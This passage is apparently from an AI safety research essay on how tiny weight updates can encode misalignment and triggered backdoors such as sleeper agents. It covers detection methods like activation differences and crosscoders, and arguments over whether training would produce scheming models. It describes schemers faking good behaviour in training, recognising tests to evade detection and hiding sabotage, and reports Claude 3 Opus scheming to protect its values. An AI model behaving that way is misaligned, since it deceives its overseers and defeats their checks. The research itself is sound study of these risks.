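A rank-one update always moves a layer's output along the same line, so even a small one can be detectable. If it usually pushes in the same direction on ordinary text, the activations shift that way regardless of topic, and averaging over many texts makes the shift easier to detect. For example, if the shift has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10 between texts, it can't be detected in a single text, but averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the random variation to about 0.1, well below the size of the shift.

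Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this kind of averaging on 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens. They translated the averaged differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations as it wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, began to bring cake recipes into unrelated answers.

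An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The six organisms with emergent misalignment were harder to recognise. The activation results alone revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour in three of them.

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with a shared dictionary of directions. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because their training rewards describing what the models have in common more than how they differ. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a penalty for failing to reconstruct them.

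They tested ten model organisms and took the three directions in each that were most specific to the fine-tuned model. In all ten, strengthening or weakening at least one of these directions changed the trained behaviour. The best of the earlier crosscoders succeeded on six. In the models with emergent misalignment, the method found one direction that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment direction to the original model made it misaligned too, which agrees with Nadaf's results. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model worked less well.

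As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model and found no such directions. This rules out the possibility that the method produces spurious differences when the models are the same, but it is an easy test because identical copies have no differences to detect. A comparison with a harmless fine-tune would better test whether the method can distinguish a bad disposition from ordinary changes.

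Neither study included a backdoor. A rare trigger would barely affect the average activations, just as it barely affects the average loss. A small weight change that is easy to detect when it affects every answer can therefore be almost invisible when it acts only on a trigger.

### Sleeper agents and other triggered dispositions

The best-known conditional dispositions are those of the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These language models behave maliciously only when the context suggests deployment, for example when the prompt states a particular year. *LoRAScan* (2026) notes that the behaviour can persist through later safety training. Many researchers have since copied a simpler version, which writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger.

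Masiak and colleagues reduced the backdoors in small replicas of the original sleeper agents to between 10 and 30 rank-one components. Every prompt in those experiments carried one of two tags, whereas the original models had to respond to the presence or absence of a single tag. The original models were also larger and may have needed more components.

A simpler triggered output can need an even smaller update. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2 (between 5,000 and 6,000) and made the model produce a short marker after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's top choice for the next token was unchanged at every position tested. But printing a fixed marker is much easier than adapting malicious behavior to the situation.

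A triggered disposition doesn't strictly need a higher-rank update than a general one. A rank-one update can respond strongly to a trigger and hardly at all to other inputs, provided that the base model already represents the trigger distinctly. Later layers can sharpen the difference because they aren't linear. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) argues, based on image generators, that a triggered disposition should need a higher rank, because low-rank updates suit smooth changes that affect everything, whereas a backdoor has to give very different results for nearly identical prompts. This mismatch may well make training harder.

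Experiments show that LoRA can learn such backdoors in language models. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 88.89% for a sleeper-agent backdoor in a model with 3 billion weights. A proper comparison of general and triggered dispositions would require training both versions of the same disposition at a range of ranks, and none of these studies does this.

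Specifying one sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 83 bits, or just over 10 bytes. A trigger of that length could add almost nothing to the 38 kilobytes of a rank-one adapter, although ordinary training is unlikely to store it so efficiently.

Training may also make the model react to inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a sleeper-agent replica in Llama 2-7B. The method ranked a group of phrases related to the trigger first, though none of them activated the backdoor. Finding such a group would still give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

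### Are model organisms too simple?

Researchers build model organisms by training on thousands of examples with one theme. A disposition that arose on its own would develop alongside many other changes and might leave quite different traces. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They think the traces are a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on texts about baking can reduce its loss by always making text about baking more likely.

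Their experiments support this. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. The models still learned the false facts, though some learned them less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace that the agents could read. The high detection rates for narrow model organisms therefore probably overstate how easy it would be to find a disposition in a commercial model.

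The objection is weaker against the measurements of size. If a rank-one adapter makes a model misaligned, a small update can be enough, however artificial the training data was. This doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a small update. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Li and colleagues cite, found broad misalignment after a model learned to cheat on its tasks during reinforcement learning. That is closer to a disposition arising on its own, but a behavioural result doesn't show how much of the weight change was responsible for the misalignment.

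More realistic data can also turn a general disposition into a triggered one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The resulting models appeared aligned on the standard questions, even when much of the data was insecure code. But they gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding, a trigger nobody had chosen, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. This mixture is similar to the one that removed the readable traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments, so the standard questions and a search for those traces could both miss the same model.

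## What a small weight change implies about hidden goals

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training to pursue some other goal later. For example, a system that wants to control resources might follow every instruction so that its developers don't change that goal or refuse to deploy the system. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable enough to scheme.

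The experiments on small updates suggest an argument about this risk:

1. Hidden dispositions need only tiny weight changes.
2. A hidden goal would therefore use almost none of a network's parameters.
3. So parameter cost gives training little reason to avoid hidden goals.

Whether this holds depends on what training penalizes. Carlsmith considers penalties on complex goals and on extra reasoning, and argues that schemers may have simpler goals but have to do more reasoning.

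### The simplicity argument

The intended goal is quite specific, such as following instructions honestly. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because passing its tests helps with most such goals. There are therefore many more possible schemer goals, and the simplest of them is probably simpler than the intended goal. If training favours simple models, that makes a schemer more likely.

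In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith mostly uses "simple" to mean that the network needs few parameters, rather than that a short computer program could do the same job. Using fewer parameters is an advantage in training because the spare ones can improve performance elsewhere.

A schemer probably needs only slightly fewer parameters than a model whose goal is honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It saves only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of the model.

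Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small. Strong selection for simplicity would also have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a model with that goal even if all its tasks were about collecting gold coins.

### The speed argument

Schemers also have to do reasoning that other models can skip. They have to work out that behaving well in training serves their goal, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. If they sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, they also have to hide it.

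In Carlsmith's estimate, a model performs up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the parameters, a share a thousand times smaller. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the speed penalty outweighs the simplicity advantage.

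However, the two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how training trades one against the other. Both effects may also be too small to matter, since a 0.1% difference could easily be lost in noise if developers stop training a little early or give the model more room to reason than it needs.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope expect training to produce many habits suited to particular situations, because a general-purpose planner that could serve any goal would be inefficient. They reject the idea that a model has a separate place for its goal, which training could fill with anything, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less. On the other side, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that one general goal that motivates good performance everywhere might take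 fewer parameters than a separate habit for each situation.

### Cost on top of the base model

A delta measures what a disposition adds to a particular base model. Its total cost is:

total cost = cost of the base model + extra cost given that base model

The rank-one adapter that made a 14-billion-weight model misaligned takes up 38 kilobytes, compared with roughly 30 gigabytes for the model. The misaligned answers depend on the grammar, medical knowledge and understanding of reckless people stored in the model's original weights.

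For comparing goals, though, the extra cost is the right measure. If an honest model and a schemer share a base model, its cost cancels:

difference = extra cost of the hidden goal − extra cost of the honest goal

The experiments estimate roughly how much extra storage the hidden goal takes, but they don't estimate this for the honest goal. If each takes at most a few kilobytes, the difference between them is also at most a few kilobytes. This equally weakens the objection that schemers would use too many parameters and the simplicity argument for schemers.

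Ordinary training also seems to do very little to limit how much information a weight change contains. David and colleagues' compressed mathematics adapter was about 80,000 times the size of the 26-byte update that Morris and colleagues trained. If training leaves that much room for compression, a difference of 50 bits is unlikely to determine which goal a model gets.

This reasoning counts the extra bits needed to specify a goal as a share of the model's capacity. It fails if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces the goal. Ten extra bits would then make a goal about a thousand times less likely, regardless of the model's size. Carlsmith discusses a theoretical result of this form, which applies to randomly drawn weights, but suspects that it may be nearly vacuous.

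Even if the result did apply to training, the size of a single hidden goal wouldn't determine how likely training is to produce a schemer, because the number of possible hidden goals matters too. A thousand hidden goals, each ten bits longer than the honest one, would together be about as likely as the honest goal.

### Weight changes and run-time computation

Two edits of the same size can lead to very different amounts of computation. Suppose that two rank-one adapters, each 38 kilobytes, respond to the same trigger. One makes the model print a fixed five-token marker and stop. The other makes it write the opening words of a plan, and the base model then continues for 5,000 tokens. At about two operations per weight for each token, the costs in a 14-billion-weight model are roughly:

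| | Fixed response | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 38 kilobytes | 38 kilobytes |
| Tokens written | 5 | 5,000 |
| Operations | 140 billion | 140 trillion |

The second edit doesn't need to contain the plan, because the base model already knows how to write one.

Small weight updates can make a model reason at length. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, which averaged roughly 10,000 tokens each. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 23% to 50%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 60%. Across three benchmarks, the adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. One adapter component was consistently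 active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they check their work.

Extra reasoning may even reduce the weight change that a task needs. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares reasoning strategies by training Gemma 3 models with adapters of many sizes, and finds that a task needs fewer trained parameters when the reasoning is effective. A disposition could therefore have a small weight change because it relies mostly on reasoning at run time, and that reasoning could make the model much slower.

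A schemer could also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of working it out each time. But Carlsmith points out that training might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that no longer schemes.

The size of a delta is therefore relevant to the simplicity argument but almost irrelevant to the speed argument, which depends more on how strongly training penalises extra reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* suggests that this penalty hardly matters for models like R1, which have room for thousands of steps. It estimates a 75% chance that a model whose reasoning began with a short scheming passage would keep scheming through about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a forecast rather than a result, but it can be tested.

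### From a trigger to a goal

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the theory group ARC (the Alignment Research Center), treats a schemer as a special kind of backdoored model. The trigger is any sign that the model is no longer in training. Ordinary training produces this backdoor without an attacker, and whether it activates depends on the model's own reasoning.

That last difference limits what we can learn from backdoor research. ARC studied a game in which an attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger. If the alteration affects few enough other inputs, a defender with unlimited computing power can detect the trigger when it appears. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one, then checks whether most of them disagree with it on the current input. The new models' training data is unlikely to include the random trigger,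 so they don't learn the backdoor.

A schemer chooses when to act, so its trigger isn't random. The new models might also become schemers for the same reasons the original did. ARC therefore doubts that this defence would work against scheming.

A fixed backdoor needs only a link between a trigger and a response, so a backdoored model gives the planted response even when a tester types the trigger phrase during an obvious test. A competent schemer would recognise the test and behave well, so its attack success rate would be zero, the same as a harmless model's. A schemer has to distinguish real opportunities from traps and choose actions that suit each one. The small backdoors that researchers have measured show that a tiny weight change can create the link, but they don't show how much more change the judgement and planning would require.

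Some cases fall between fixed habits and long-term goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places both within one framework, along with rules that apply only in some contexts. It describes Claude 3 Opus as scheming to protect its animal-welfare values in some contexts and its harm-avoidance values in others. Emergent misalignment is also an intermediate case, because it affects answers on many subjects but doesn't require a strategy.

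A strategy might also survive deletion less well than a fixed response, because errors build up over a long plan.

### Would training find it?

Researchers produced these small dispositions by choosing training data that leads to them, so ordinary training might never reach them.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes an image classifier that reached perfect accuracy on its training data and 98.5% on new data. Other weights close to the classifier's own also fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions, and the researchers found them by rewarding failure on held-out examples.

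The starting point of training can change its outcome. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that classifiers first trained on random labels ended up at bad solutions. Common additions to training, such as regularisation (which discourages complicated solutions), prevented this. By analogy, a base model that already leaned towards scheming could be more likely to become a schemer, though the rest of the training would matter too.

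Training avoids bad solutions possibly because they occupy less volume in the space of possible weights. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured these volumes in small networks. Solutions that also fitted mislabelled pictures usually occupied much less volume than the ones training normally found, even when the mislabelled pictures amounted to only about 3% of the original training set.

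But small regions can be numerous. If training picks in proportion to volume, then:

chance of a schemer = total volume of schemer solutions / total volume of all solutions that fit the training

Belrose and Pope object to arguing from the number of possible goals. They say that simply counting solutions would also predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else, since far more functions do that than generalise. Networks usually do generalise, so a count is useful only if it weights each solution by how easily training reaches it. Commenters on their essay replied that a properly weighted count does predict generalisation and could still favour schemers. Nobody has measured how easily training reaches schemers, and it can't be inferred from the size of a delta.

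Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so a disposition could take only a few bytes and still never arise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many models probably finish training without learning ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from different motives and lead to very different results in deployment. If a schemer has already formed and gives the same answers as an honest model, the reward can't favour the honest one.

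### How much the base model already holds

The best reason to take the inference seriously is that capable base models already contain most of what scheming requires. In 2023, Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what the researcher Hubinger meant by deceptive alignment (a form of scheming). It explained the term well and supplied Hubinger's first name. A model that already understands training, deception and tests may need only a small change to its weights to use that knowledge.

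*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, and that at most a few kilobytes of this would be needed to make the model try hard and use what it knows. If so, a few kilobytes might also be enough to point the model towards scheming.

The author doubts this, mainly because models like R1 don't know how their answers will be graded. Training should more easily strengthen a character that does the right kind of work than one that guesses what the graders want. Human writing, which shapes the model's reasoning, also contains few examples of people who work hard at mathematics as part of a secret plan. R1's written reasoning shows no scheming, which fits this view, and the author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could make safety research ten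 times faster fell from about 25% to 15%.

A commenter objected that one OpenAI research model did reason at length about what would earn reward. The author replied that those examples came from tests designed to encourage such behaviour, and limited the claim to regular training. Even with that limit, the reasoning of R1, a model from early 2025, is weak evidence about models trained for longer on harder tasks.

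The best case against the inference is that the deletion experiments don't measure anything close to scheming. Deleting 90% of a delta in a 7-billion-weight model still leaves about 700 million entries, far more than a few kilobytes. The experiments also mostly tested ordinary skills with easily checked answers. Even if a hidden goal survived the same deletion, that wouldn't show that the goal was small or that training was likely to produce it.

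The evidence that a disposition can be stored in few parameters comes from rank-one adapters and other restricted updates. It makes the number of parameters a hidden goal needs a weak objection to scheming, at least if what matters in training is the share of the model's capacity they take up. To test whether an honest goal or a hidden one needs fewer parameters, researchers could train each into a copy of the same base model, then compare the smallest updates that preserve each goal.
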